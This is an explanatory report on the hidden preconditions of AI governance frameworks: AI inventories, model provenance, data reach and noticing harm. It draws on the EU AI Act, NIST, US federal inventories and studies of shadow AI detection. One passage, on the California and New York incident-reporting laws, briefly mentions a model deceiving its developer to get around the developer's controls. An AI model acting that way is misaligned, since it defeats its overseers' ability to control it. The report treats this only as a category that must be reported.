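# The hidden preconditions of AI governance frameworks

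## What the main frameworks require, and what they take for granted

AI governance frameworks are laws, standards and guidelines for how organizations should build, buy and use artificial intelligence. Some are statutes enforced with fines, while others are voluntary documents that companies adopt because customers or auditors expect them to. Under most frameworks, an organization works out which of its AI systems could do serious harm, assigns people and controls to those systems, keeps records, and reports to an authority when something goes wrong.

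The method works only if an organization already has a list of the AI systems it uses, with an owner and basic facts for each (an AI inventory). The organization also needs to know which model each system runs and where that model came from (model provenance), as well as which data the system was trained on, draws on or could open (data reach). Finally, it needs to notice when a system harms someone. Whether organizations can do these four things is an empirical question that the frameworks mostly leave open.

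### The frameworks in outline

The EU AI Act is a regulation, so it binds organizations directly in every member state. It also covers companies elsewhere whose systems produce output for use in the Union. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing with updates to October 2026, describes four tiers. A few practices are illegal, high-risk systems face heavy duties, some other systems face transparency duties, and the rest are unregulated. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software and credit scoring among the high-risk uses. In July 2026, Parliament and the Council amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which, among other changes, moved the start of the duties for such uses to December 2027.

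Duties under the Act depend on an organization's role. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the text, contains the current definitions. A provider is whoever develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organization that uses an AI system under its own authority. For example, if a bank buys a chatbot from a software company, the bank is a deployer and the software company is the provider.

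The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure, manage) and breaks each into numbered outcomes such as GOVERN 1.6, which calls for mechanisms to inventory AI systems. ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, similar to older ISO standards for quality and information security. It is voluntary too, but an outside auditor can certify a company against it, and a customer can make certification a condition of a contract.

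The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is binding EU law on personal data, whatever technology handles the data. It requires organizations to keep records of their processing, assess the impact of risky processing in advance, and notify the authorities of data breaches. In the United States, a 2022 statute and memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget, the latest major one from April 2025, require most federal agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI use cases and apply minimum safeguards to the "high-impact" ones. These rules bind agencies and affect companies only as suppliers.

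Two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require developers of the most powerful AI models to report critical safety incidents. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, find that New York's final text adopts California's definition of these incidents. The definition includes death or injury caused by loss of control of a model. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk.

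### Stated and implied preconditions

That last category illustrates what a precondition is. A developer can report that a model deceived it only if it has detected the deception, so the reporting duty depends on an ability to detect it. A precondition is a capacity an organization must already have before a rule can have its intended effect. A capacity is a precondition if an organization that sincerely wants to comply, but lacks that capacity, could comply only by luck.

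An organization that lacks the capacity to meet a duty is still bound by it. If a company's recruiters use a screening tool that head office doesn't know about and nobody informs the applicants, the company is in breach, but the applicants still get no benefit from the rule.

Some frameworks, such as GOVERN 1.6 and the rules for US agencies, explicitly call for an inventory of AI systems. The AI Act only implies the need for one. It places no general duty on deployers to list their AI systems, yet hardly any of their duties make sense without such a list. Article 4 is the broadest case, because it already applies and covers every AI system, high-risk or not. In its amended form, it requires providers and deployers to take measures that support the AI literacy of staff who operate or use AI on their behalf, taking into account the context of use. An employer that does not know which staff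 use AI, or for what, can buy a general course for everybody but cannot fit the training to how they use AI.

GOVERN 1.6 states its inventory requirement openly, so a critic can fairly say that the requirement is not hidden. Stating it gives auditors something to look for, and agencies publish their inventories, so outsiders can search them for gaps. But a text can name a capacity without explaining how to acquire it, how to test whether an organization has it, or what to do if the organization lacks it. NIST's companion Playbook gives some guidance on method, suggesting that organizations make someone responsible for the inventory and decide which facts an entry should hold. It offers little on how to find undeclared systems or judge whether a list is complete. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (Simons and Broniatowski, 2026), which tested the NIST framework with simulated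 lending staff, similarly suggests in general terms that adoption may depend on "governance conditions the framework does not create by itself."

The AI Act has some fallbacks. Under Article 26(8), a public authority that finds its high-risk system missing from the EU database must not use the system. Under Article 26(5), a deployer that cannot reach the provider after a serious incident takes on the provider's reporting duty. Both fallbacks depend on the deployer already knowing that it has the system.

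Methods for complying with the EU AI Act may still be published. The Act relies on harmonised standards to turn its requirements into technical practice, but by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management for providers, according to the European Parliament briefing. An amendment to the Act requires the European Commission to write guidelines on Article 26, the main list of deployer duties. The draft guidelines that the Commission issued in May 2026 covered only which systems are high-risk.

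### A worked example: buying a CV-screening service

Suppose a logistics company buys a service that reads CVs and ranks applicants. The vendor took a general-purpose model (the base model) from another firm, trained it further on past hiring decisions (fine-tuning), and sells the result under its own name. The vendor is the provider and the logistics company is the deployer. The firm that made the base model supplies the vendor but has no contract with the logistics company.

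The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) leave classification to the vendor, under the supervision of national authorities. The vendor classifies a system by its intended purpose, meaning the use specified in the vendor's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A CV screener is nearly a textbook case of a high-risk system, since the Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that analyse and filter job applications, as Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* sets out. Having a recruiter make the final decision does not remove the tool from this category. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, notes that a tool may be high-risk wherever it materially influences the decision.

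Article 6(3) exempts listed systems from the high-risk classification if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task. A vendor that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system. Slaughter and May's *A look at the Annex 1 and 3 EU AI Act guidelines* adds that the exemption is unavailable for a system that profiles people, and ranking applicants by predicted suitability will usually be profiling. So the employer has to know what the product does with a CV in enough detail to question a vendor's "not high-risk" label. Its ability to check is limited, because the Act lets national authorities request the vendor's written assessment but gives employers no matching right, and the 2026 amendment dropped the short summary of the vendor's grounds from the public register entry.

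The employer also needs to know some of the system's version history. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. The European Union's amendment treats a system as on the market from the day the first unit of its type and model went on sale. Replacing the base model might well be a significant change, but the employer would learn of the replacement only if the vendor announced it.

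Once the system counts as high-risk, the employer's own duties come from Article 26, which the 2026 amendment did not change (European Commission, *Article 26*). Article 26(2) requires the employer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. To do that, the employer must know who acts on the rankings, which may include depot managers and an outside recruitment agency as well as the personnel department. It must also know what happens to low-ranked applications. If nobody opens them, an overseer who reviews the shortlist never sees the people the system rejected.

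Article 26(4) requires the employer to ensure that input data, to the extent the employer controls it, is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. To do this, the employer has to know what data the service receives. If an administrator connected the service to the personnel database so that it could recognise former employees, it may be receiving old sickness records along with the CVs.

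Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, but only logs under their control. An employer must therefore know whether the service produces logs, where they are stored and who can delete them. With a cloud service, the vendor often holds the logs, which narrows the employer's duty but also makes it harder for the employer to reconstruct why the system ranked an applicant last. Article 26 does not oblige employers to negotiate for control of the logs.

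Notice is perhaps the easiest duty to miss. Before using a high-risk system at the workplace, an employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers (Article 26(7)). Article 26(11) covers outside applicants by requiring deployers to inform people when a listed high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them. An employer that first discovers the tool in an annual review has already missed the deadline for notifying its own staff who applied for promotion through it.

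The duties to monitor and to report incidents, both in Article 26(5), demand the most knowledge. Suppose the service marks down applicants with degrees from certain countries, and the effect falls mostly on one ethnic group. Unlawful discrimination like this can be a serious incident, because the Act's definition includes infringements of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Each rejection looks ordinary by itself, and the pattern appears only when somebody compares outcomes across many applications, using data on ethnic origin that most employers do not hold. The amended Act permits deployers of high-risk systems to process such data for bias detection where strictly necessary, under strict safeguards, but this permission creates no obligation to look for bias. The duty to report applies where deployers "have identified" a serious incident, so an employer that monitors as the vendor's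 instructions prescribe and never runs the comparison may have nothing to report.

If it does identify one, it must immediately inform the vendor first, and then any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. To do that, it needs a name and a working contact for the vendor. The vendor must also report. Under Article 75 as amended, a provider generally reports to the Commission's AI Office if the same company or group developed both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on, and to national authorities otherwise. In this example the model came from elsewhere, so the vendor reports to a national authority.

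The employer may not know which base model its service uses. Article 25(4) requires the vendor and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs, and the amendment added fines for breaches, but the employer is not a party to that agreement. The vendor's technical documentation must record any use of third parties' pre-trained systems, but that documentation is for the authorities. The employer does receive the instructions for use, which must cover accuracy, known risks and oversight measures, but the Act does not list the base model among their required contents. If the model's maker announces that one version misreads foreign qualifications, the employer may not know whether its own service is affected.

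All of this assumes that the employer knows it has bought an AI system. But a recruiter might simply paste CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and ask for the best ten. If the chatbot's provider markets it for every sort of task and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission's draft guidelines would treat hiring as part of its intended purpose, and the employer remains a deployer. If the provider clearly excluded such uses, the employer may have changed the chatbot's intended purpose, which under Article 25(1) can make the employer the provider of a high-risk system, with far heavier duties. The chatbot's original provider would normally have to hand over documentation and explain known failures, but Article 25(2) releases it from that duty if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. One employee's shortcut could therefore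 give the employer the heaviest role in the Act without the documentation it would need to fulfil it.

### Which provisions rest on which capacities

The table shows how selected provisions depend on the four capacities. "Stated" means the text names the capacity or a large part of it, and "implied" means the provision cannot work as intended without it. A dash means the provision does not directly depend on the capacity.

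| Provision | Legal force | AI inventory | Model provenance | Data reach | Noticing harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Art. 4: AI literacy | Binding | Implied | – | – | – |
| AI Act, Art. 11 and Annex IV: provider's technical documentation | Binding | – | Stated | Stated | – |
| AI Act, Art. 26(2): human oversight | Binding | Implied | – | – | Implied |
| AI Act, Art. 26(4): input data | Binding | Implied | – | Stated, for inputs the deployer controls | – |
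| AI Act, Art. 26(5): monitoring and incidents | Binding | Implied | Implied | Implied | Monitoring stated, recognising an incident implied |
| AI Act, Art. 26(6): logs | Binding | Implied | – | – | – |
| AI Act, Art. 26(7) and (11): notice to workers and applicants | Binding | Implied | – | – | – |
| NIST GOVERN 1.6: inventory | Voluntary | Stated | – | – | – |
| NIST MANAGE 3.2: monitoring of pre-trained models | Voluntary | Implied | Implied | – | Stated |
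| ISO/IEC 42001, Annex A: controls on data and operation | Voluntary, certifiable | Implied | Implied | Stated | Stated |
| GDPR, Art. 30: records of processing | Binding | Implied | – | Stated, for personal data | – |
| US rules on federal agencies' AI | Binding on agencies | Stated | Implied | Stated, for high-impact uses | Stated, for high-impact uses |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act: incident reports | Binding on frontier developers | – | – | – | Implied |

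Model provenance is the capacity these texts most often leave unstated. Only the provider's technical documentation states it, and no provision in the table requires an organization that only uses AI to find out which model it is using. Data reach is stated more often, largely because data protection law already covered it. However, GDPR records are organized by processing activity, such as "recruitment", so a company can add an AI ranking step to its recruitment without opening a new record.

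The other three capacities depend on the inventory. Nobody can trace a system to its model, map its data or monitor it under the framework without first knowing that the system exists. Provenance and data reach are fairly independent of each other. An IT department can establish which folders a tool can open without knowing which model it uses. Monitoring uses both, because when the quality of the rankings drops, the employer has to find out whether the vendor changed the model or someone changed the data feed.

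A company can still learn of harm from an AI tool that is missing from its inventory. A rejected applicant complains or a trade union asks questions, and the company discovers the tool when it investigates the harm. It then adds the tool to the inventory, too late to meet the duties that apply before first use.

Even the list depends on an earlier judgment about what counts as AI. The Act covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs, and under the European Commission's draft guidelines, not every automated decision-making system meets that definition. A scoring spreadsheet with fixed weights probably doesn't meet it, but probably would if it gained a feature that learns the weights from past hires, even though the recruiters who use it may see the same screen as before.

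## Listing the AI in use: the record of US government agencies

An executive order of December 2020 first required US federal agencies to list their AI, and Congress put the duty into law two years later with the Advancing American AI Act. Agencies must list planned uses as well as current ones, and share their lists with each other and the public. Few organizations have tried so publicly to list their AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, checks the lists.

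Agencies count AI use cases. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) quotes the official definition of a use case, which covers any specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI to advance its work. The Department of Defense is exempt from some of the reporting requirements, but it counted 378 uses as of February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026).

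### How an agency makes an inventory, and where it goes wrong

To make an inventory, an agency has to define AI, choose what counts as one entry, find the systems, give each one an owner and a classification, and keep the list current. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the closest view of this work, at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. Auditors tested the IRS's internal inventory, interviewed its staff and looked for tools missing from the list.

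IRS officials told the auditors that the definition of AI keeps changing, because government-wide guidance has used different ones. The 2023 guidance required agencies to list every regression model (a common statistical technique), however simple, but the 2024 guidance did not. An agency could therefore drop a model from its list while still using it as before. Agencies also list things that are not AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) listed two AI uses for cybersecurity, one of which was not AI, according to DHS officials. DHS reviewed entries before adding them but did not check whether they were AI. It has since made an inventory manager in each of its components responsible for accuracy and required these managers to consult people who know the technology.

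Counting uses rather than models makes sense because the same model can be harmless in one office and pose serious risks in another. But people can disagree about what counts as a separate use. The IRS had a tool that helped select tax returns to audit for research, and two other business units now use it to select audits for noncompliance. The IRS listed all three applications in one entry. GAO thought they should be separate, but IRS officials disagreed because the goals were similar. A single entry gives all three applications one start date and one risk classification, although the units deal with different groups of taxpayers.

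The IRS looked for AI systems mostly by asking staff to submit them. This works only if staff know that they have AI and that the request applies to them. Officials responsible for the contract with ID.me, which verifies taxpayers' identities partly with biometrics, did not know that the company used AI. Officials in the Criminal Investigation unit knew about their AI tools, which gather online information for building cases, but left them out partly because they found the rules on commercial products unclear. They said they might also have worried about exposing sensitive work. They later planned to submit seven more uses.

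An agency can also search its contracts for AI. By May 2025 the IRS had not done this for existing contracts, and a procurement official said thousands of documents remained unexamined. Officials explained that keyword searches have limits because a contract usually describes the result the agency wants and may never mention AI. The IRS owned contract-management software, listed in its AI inventory, with an AI search function that could have helped.

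Each AI use at the IRS has an owner, a leader in the business unit responsible for it, but at least a tenth of entries failed to name every unit involved. The central team that maintains the list also needs staff. In early 2025, after staff cuts, it suspended its quality reviews, which had required long meetings with owners. It began to accept entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit, reasoning that a partial entry was better than none. This was a reasonable choice for a short-staffed team, which at least learns that the system exists, but such an entry has too little information to judge the system's risk. GAO found quality problems in 62 entries, and more than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit.

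The classification of an AI use determines which safeguards apply. Under guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a use is high-impact if its output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. So whoever classifies it needs to know both what the software does and what staff do with its output.

Then the list goes out of date. The IRS had started 43 of its uses before it first published an inventory in August 2022, but did not add them to its internal list until 2023 or later. It took until June 2025 to list a tool for spotting possible insider threats that it had begun in November 2022. Public lists can lag too. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, began running a high-impact translation tool in June 2025. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*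 (2026) reports that DHS's public inventory listed it as not yet deployed until an update in July 2026.

### What the auditors found

GAO's first broad check covered 23 civilian agencies, of which 20 reported about 1,200 current and planned AI uses. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), five agencies gave comprehensive information on each use they reported. The other 15 had inventories that were partly incomplete or inaccurate. Some, for example, omitted a project's stage, and two included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI. GAO told all 15 agencies to fix their inventories, and its updates through August 2024 still listed all 15 recommendations as open.

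The figure of five in 20, which is often the headline, describes only the entries that agencies had submitted. An agency could fill in every field for every listed use and still have unlisted systems.

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which supports small firms with loans and contracts, published no AI inventory from 2021 to 2023 because its officials believed it had no reportable AI. But it had adopted a machine-learning tool in 2021 to prevent fraud in its pandemic loan programs. Officials said they had not looked for AI outside the office of the chief information officer, according to GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* (May 2026).

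In 2024 the SBA introduced a central submission form for the whole agency, which turned up uses it had missed, and drew up an internal list of 21 uses. It promised on its website to publish an inventory by December 2024 but did not. Officials could not tell GAO why, because the staff responsible had left and nobody had documented the key decisions. The SBA paused all its AI uses in March 2025 and published its first inventory a year later, listing seven early-stage projects.

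The SBA's 2024 list also shows why a public inventory is an imperfect test of whether an agency knows what AI it has, since agencies may withhold sensitive uses and some research. The IRS's internal list had 126 active uses in June 2025, up from 10 in 2022, and the agency could withhold 65 of the 126 from the public. Anyone who saw only the public list would have badly underestimated how much of its own AI the IRS knew about. The auditors saw the internal list and showed that it also had gaps.

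DHS is the most disputed case. Its January 2026 inventory covered more than 200 AI uses, and ICE had nearly doubled its number since the previous July, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). In February, GAO found that this inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). This was an improvement on the department's 2023 inventory, in which GAO had found gaps. But Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, accuse DHS and ICE of failing to meet even the minimal transparency standards set by the Trump administration. They argue that the public cannot assess the risks of particular systems from the entries.

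Mobile Fortify, for example, is an ICE app that sends face images, fingerprints and photos of identity documents to matching systems run by Customs and Border Protection (CBP). DHS lists it as deployed and high-impact. ICE states in the entry that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models. The entry's answer to the question about monitoring for harm to privacy or civil rights is that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." It includes no monitoring results or error rate, so readers can't tell from it how often the app misidentifies people. The entry can still pass an audit that checks for required information.

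Both judgments can be sound because they are about different questions. GAO's finding also does not show that the public list is complete. According to EconoTimes, DHS's inspector general found in an earlier audit that the department had kept 66 uses on its internal inventory out of public reporting without formal justification.

### Three releases compared

*Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) compares the consolidated files for 2023, 2024 and 2025. This comparison can show what happens to an entry over time, which an audit of a single inventory cannot. A palimpsest is a manuscript scraped and written over, and the title refers to how each release replaces the one before.

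The inventory grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 2,133 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025. The questions also changed, with 10 fields in 2023, 62 in 2024 and 36 in 2025.

Das and colleagues could not rely on identification numbers alone to follow a use of AI from one year to the next. The 2024 file had none, the 2023 and 2025 files used different formats, and 704 of the 2025 entries had no number. The researchers first matched entries whose identifiers or titles were identical, or where one title began with the other. They scored the remaining entries on how similar their titles, descriptions and bureaus were. An algorithm then proposed the best match for each entry, and one of the researchers reviewed the high-scoring pairs by hand.

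The similarity scores were not enough to determine whether two listed uses were the same. The reviewer accepted "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90" as the same use, although the pair scored only 0.51 out of 1. A pair of virtual assistants scored higher, at 0.56, but the reviewer could not tell whether they were the same.

This work produced 1,332 matches between 2024 and 2025, but found only 150 uses that appear in all three releases. Roughly 800 of the 2024 entries have no accepted match in 2025. Agencies may have retired some of those systems and renamed, merged or split others, but the files do not show which. The growth figures are also hard to interpret because they include new AI, older AI that agencies had only just found, and changes in how agencies divide their work into entries.

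The inventories also leave out much everyday use. In 2025 OMB moved common commercial tools into a separate file, where each agency stated only whether it used such products for each of 20 tasks. Of the 45 agencies in that file, 37 named Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. The file doesn't show what data these tools handle or who oversees them.

Das and colleagues checked whether entries became more or less informative by comparing answers only where the rules required one in both 2024 and 2025, so that they wouldn't count a dropped question as a missing answer. In the table, a gain is a question left blank in 2024 but answered in 2025, and a loss is the reverse.

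| Question | Matched uses that had to answer in both years | Gains (Department of Justice) | Losses (Department of Veterans Affairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What data does the use rely on? | 548 | 140 (105) | 46 (34) |
| Does it involve personally identifiable information? | 485 | 102 (100) | 90 (76) |
| Does it have a security authorization? | 548 | 110 (105) | 89 (84) |

Across these three questions and a fourth on how the agency obtained the system, the Department of Justice accounted for 89% of all gains and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) for 84% of all losses. The government-wide average therefore describes almost no individual agency. When one department fills in more than a hundred blanks in a year, the most likely explanation is that its staff changed how they completed the form. OMB had also reworded the question about data, so the comparison for that question is less exact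 than the others.

The VA disclosed less about its Care Assessment Needs Score in 2025 than in 2024. In 2024 it described the tool's data in detail, from laboratory results to social history, and listed race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status among the model's inputs. In 2025 it left the questions about data, demographic variables and personal information blank, though nothing in the files suggests that the tool had changed.

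Agencies also changed their answers from one year to the next. ICE's Hurricane Score rated noncitizens from one to five on the risk that they would abscond while their cases were pending. In 2024 ICE named both false positives and bias as risks. In 2025 it named only false positives and no longer listed country of origin among the demographic features. It had also said in 2024 that people could contest an outcome through an established process, but in 2025 it said that the law precluded an appeal. ICE explained none of these changes. DHS listed the tool as retired in July 2026.

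### Leaving the high-impact category

In 2024 agencies classified uses as rights-impacting, safety-impacting, both or neither. In 2025 OMB merged the first two labels into one, "high-impact", defined by the same kinds of effects, so most uses that qualified under the old labels should also have qualified under the new one.

Of 272 matched uses that were rights- or safety-impacting in 2024, agencies classified 228 as high-impact in 2025. Of the other 44, about one in six of the total, agencies labelled 16 "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact" and 28 simply not high-impact.

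Before deploying a use labeled high-impact, an agency must test it and assess its impact. It must also monitor for harm, train the people who operate the system, provide fail-safes and an appeal process, and let users give feedback. OMB told agencies to stop using any high-impact system that did not comply by April 3, 2026. If an agency decides that a use is not high-impact, it does not have to meet these minimum requirements or answer the inventory questions about them, so the public inventory does not show whether it took these steps.

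Under the rules, an agency must justify the "presumed" label in writing, but it can take the biggest step down, moving a use directly to "not high-impact", without giving a reason. The agencies gave no reason for 18 of those 28 uses.

The written justifications were often generic. Das and colleagues read all 109 that agencies supplied for the "presumed" category in 2025 and found only 69 distinct texts. The Department of Justice used one sentence, which restated the definition, for all 32 of its entries. One of these entries was for LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial product whose outputs the department described identically in 2024 and 2025. The department left the impact assessment question blank for this product in 2024, and the question no longer applied in 2025.

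A downgrade can be correct, since an agency may have been overcautious in 2024 or may have learned that staff treat a tool's output as one lead among many. DHS gave a reason of this kind in July 2026 when it downgraded a database of visa applicants, stating that officers use it as an advanced search function and do not base decisions on it. But when the reason is missing or copied, outsiders cannot tell a correct downgrade from one made for convenience. Even within the Department of Justice, the Office of Justice Programs classified PATTERN, a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, as high-impact, while the Bureau of Prisons did not.

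In DHS's July update, CBP also downgraded a mobile identity tool for travelers without a justification and erased the risk information it had already published. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that when DHS decides a system is lower risk, "the file gets thinner." ICE moved its license plate reader back to pilot status, although DHS had said the tool became operational in September 2025. Pilots are exempt from the minimum safeguards if they are limited in size and duration and meet certain other conditions. DHS upgraded one tool, used for screening at the Transportation Security Administration, to high-impact and filled in its risk information.

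### What a blank field can prove

If the rules required an answer, a blank proves that the published file is incomplete, but not that the agency failed to do the work. The VA answered the question about personal information for nearly all of its 2024 entries. In 2025 it left the question blank for all 159 entries that required an answer, although someone in the department had known the answers a year earlier.

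When the April 2026 deadline passed, the public inventory still had no safeguard information for some of DHS's high-impact uses. DHS supplied most of the missing information in July. The inventory does not show whether DHS had the safeguards in place and had not reported them, or had kept using tools that OMB had told it to stop using.

Many blanks prove even less. An agency may owe no answer because OMB dropped the question or because the use left the high-impact category. It may also be withholding the answer lawfully or have an update pending. Das and colleagues could separate required answers from optional ones only by reading each year's instructions alongside the data, and they could not do so for 2023 because that release had no data dictionary. They recommend permanent identifiers, a log of changes, a stated reason for every reclassification and separate codes for the different kinds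 of missing answer, none of which would require agencies to learn anything new about their AI.

Completed fields also call for caution, because they may not contain the information requested. In 2025, agencies left the question about potential impacts blank for 102 deployed high-impact uses, or 45% of all such uses, and 94 of the 102 belonged to the VA. Those blanks don't include DHS's AI résumé screener, which was already in use, because DHS did fill in the field. It wrote that it would identify the impacts during a later assessment.

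Auditors learned from documents and interviews about IRS tools that were missing from the published files. No analysis of the files would have revealed these tools, because a system with no entry has no blank fields to count. For an organization trying to meet its legal duties, such omissions matter more than incomplete entries.

### Public registers elsewhere

Amsterdam and Helsinki launched some of the first municipal AI registers in 2020, and a 2024 report for the Global Partnership on AI counted 69 active public repositories worldwide. Das and colleagues summarize research that found weaknesses in them. Dutch organizations disclosed selectively and varied widely in how they managed their registers. Two German platforms published no requirement to update entries and kept no earlier versions. A comparison across 72 countries found that registers rarely include questions about appeals, risks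 or outside evaluation.

These findings cover what governments disclose and how they maintain those disclosures. Measuring how many systems a register misses would require the kind of access to staff and contracts that GAO had at the IRS. Researchers will have another chance to follow entries over time when Canada replaces its first federal register, from 2025, with a second version due by the end of 2026. Das and colleagues expect the same losses there unless the government adds permanent identifiers and records which fields have changed.

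## Finding AI that nobody registered: companies

Companies seldom publish lists of their AI, and no public auditor questions their staff about missing tools the way GAO did at the IRS. Most of the evidence about companies comes from surveys and from firms that sell detection software. It concerns AI use at work that the organization has not approved or does not know about, often called shadow AI.

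### How AI gets in without approval

The simplest way for unregistered AI to enter a company is through an employee's own account with a public chatbot. A free account needs no purchase order, so it doesn't trigger the usual review. In a 2025 survey of 48,000 people by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, 58% of employees said they regularly used AI for work, more often through free public tools (70%) than through tools from their employer (42%). *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), which cites the survey, adds that 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies and 61% had avoided revealing their use. Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot.

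AI also arrives inside software that the company approved long ago. A vendor may add an AI feature in an update. *Shadow AI is already inside your company* (Adebayo, 2026) gives the example of a marketing manager who switches one on in a product the company already pays for. The company reviewed the product, but before it had the feature. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on critical infrastructure, lists these embedded features and personal accounts among the things that make an organization's AI harder to see and audit.

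Developers can download a model and run it on a laptop with a program such as Ollama or LM Studio, which keeps their queries on the machine. They can also install agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with the user's privileges. Many developers connect agents to other tools through servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, an open standard. Canale and Soulis report that a vendor examined nearly 10,000 developer environments and found that about half of the developers had at least one such server. Other staff can connect AI to company data by clicking "Allow" on a meeting assistant's request to read their calendar.

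Managers sometimes knowingly bypass an approval process. In a survey by the accounting firm EY, 47% of AI decision-makers knew that their organization had bypassed governance processes to deploy AI faster (Gonzalez, *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, 2026). Avoiding delay is one likely motive. In a survey by OneTrust, which sells governance software, 96% of respondents said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one initiative (EconoTimes, *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace*, 2026).

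The EU AI Act may not make an employer responsible for all of this. Canale and Soulis do not claim that an employer is the deployer of a tool its staff use without authorization. If the employer is not the deployer, it could owe fewer duties for AI it failed to notice than for AI it approved.

### Ways of looking for it

| Method | What it can find | What it misses | What it reveals about employees |
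|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | AI that staff recognize and will admit to using | Concealed use, AI built into other software | Only what they choose to report |
| Purchase records | Paid subscriptions and licenses | Free tools, new features in existing products | Little, apart from individual expense claims |
| Network and browser logs | Connections to known AI services | Personal devices, models that run on a laptop | Which services each person uses and when, and sometimes what they type |
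| Device scans | Installed AI tools and agents that are running | Short-lived scripts, agents that run in the cloud | Which tools each person runs and when |
| Code scanning | Calls to AI services in the company's code | Scripts that staff keep elsewhere | Who wrote the code |
| Identity and access logs | AI tools that staff have connected to company accounts | Tools with no such connection | Which applications each person has authorized |

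Questionnaires are cheap, and a company can start using them right away. How much AI they find depends partly on the question. The European Working Conditions Survey of 2024 asked people whether, at work, they used "artificial intelligence that simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations", and gave examples. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), which analyzes the answers, notes that they cover only AI that workers notice. It also compares the workers' answers with the share of companies that report using AI, across 303 combinations of industry and country, and finds a correlation of 0.86. Workers and companies therefore largely agree on where AI is common, but two measures can correlate this well even if both miss much of the AI in use.

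Some people also hide their AI use. One worker interviewed for *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) used AI every day but would not tell colleagues while the employer's policies were still drafts. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, some of whom worked under bans. Three used AI on their personal laptops instead of company devices. For these workers, a ban can mean choosing between slower work and secrecy, and they would appear compliant in their employers' logs. Anonymous questionnaires probably get franker answers, but they cannot provide the named owner that an inventory entry needs.

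Checking purchase records intrudes least on employees, but many companies don't have them in usable form. Fewer than a third of organizations know what they spend on AI software, according to *'A scramble for visibility and control, as spend surges'* (Hale, 2026). Even complete purchase records would omit the free public tools that most of the AI users in the 48,000-person survey relied on. Like the IRS's contracts, purchase records may also describe a service without mentioning AI.

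Companies usually look for AI in network logs by comparing the traffic with a catalog of known services. Microsoft's product lists more than 31,000 applications but cannot discover one that is missing from its catalog. Canale and Soulis point out that the logs also do not identify the program behind a connection. An approved application and an employee's unapproved script look identical in the logs if both call the same AI provider.

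Encrypted traffic can reveal far more than the name of an AI tool. One team used the lengths of the pieces in which chatbots send their answers to reconstruct 27% of responses and infer the topic of 53%. An employer that used such methods would learn what its staff were asking about, although an inventory requires only the tool's name. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) proposes a less intrusive version that would recognize unknown AI services by the timing and pattern of their traffic and register them automatically. The paper presents only a design and does not test how often it would mistake other software for AI.

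Canale and Soulis ran such a test on the device itself. They wrote 12 small agents and ran them on a Windows computer along with 9 harmless programs. Some of the harmless programs behaved exactly like an agent but contacted a service unrelated to AI. They repeated the test five times and counted an agent as detected if a method caught it in most runs.

Two rules that looked only at behavior, such as running commands while connected to the internet, caught 9 and 10 of the 12 agents. But each also flagged 4 of the 9 harmless programs, including a routine software package installation. A detector that searched for known products caught none of the agents, because home-made agents have no product name. The researchers' own tool, Agent Detector, combines behavior with a check on whether the program is communicating with a known AI service. It caught all 12 agents and flagged none of the harmless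 programs.

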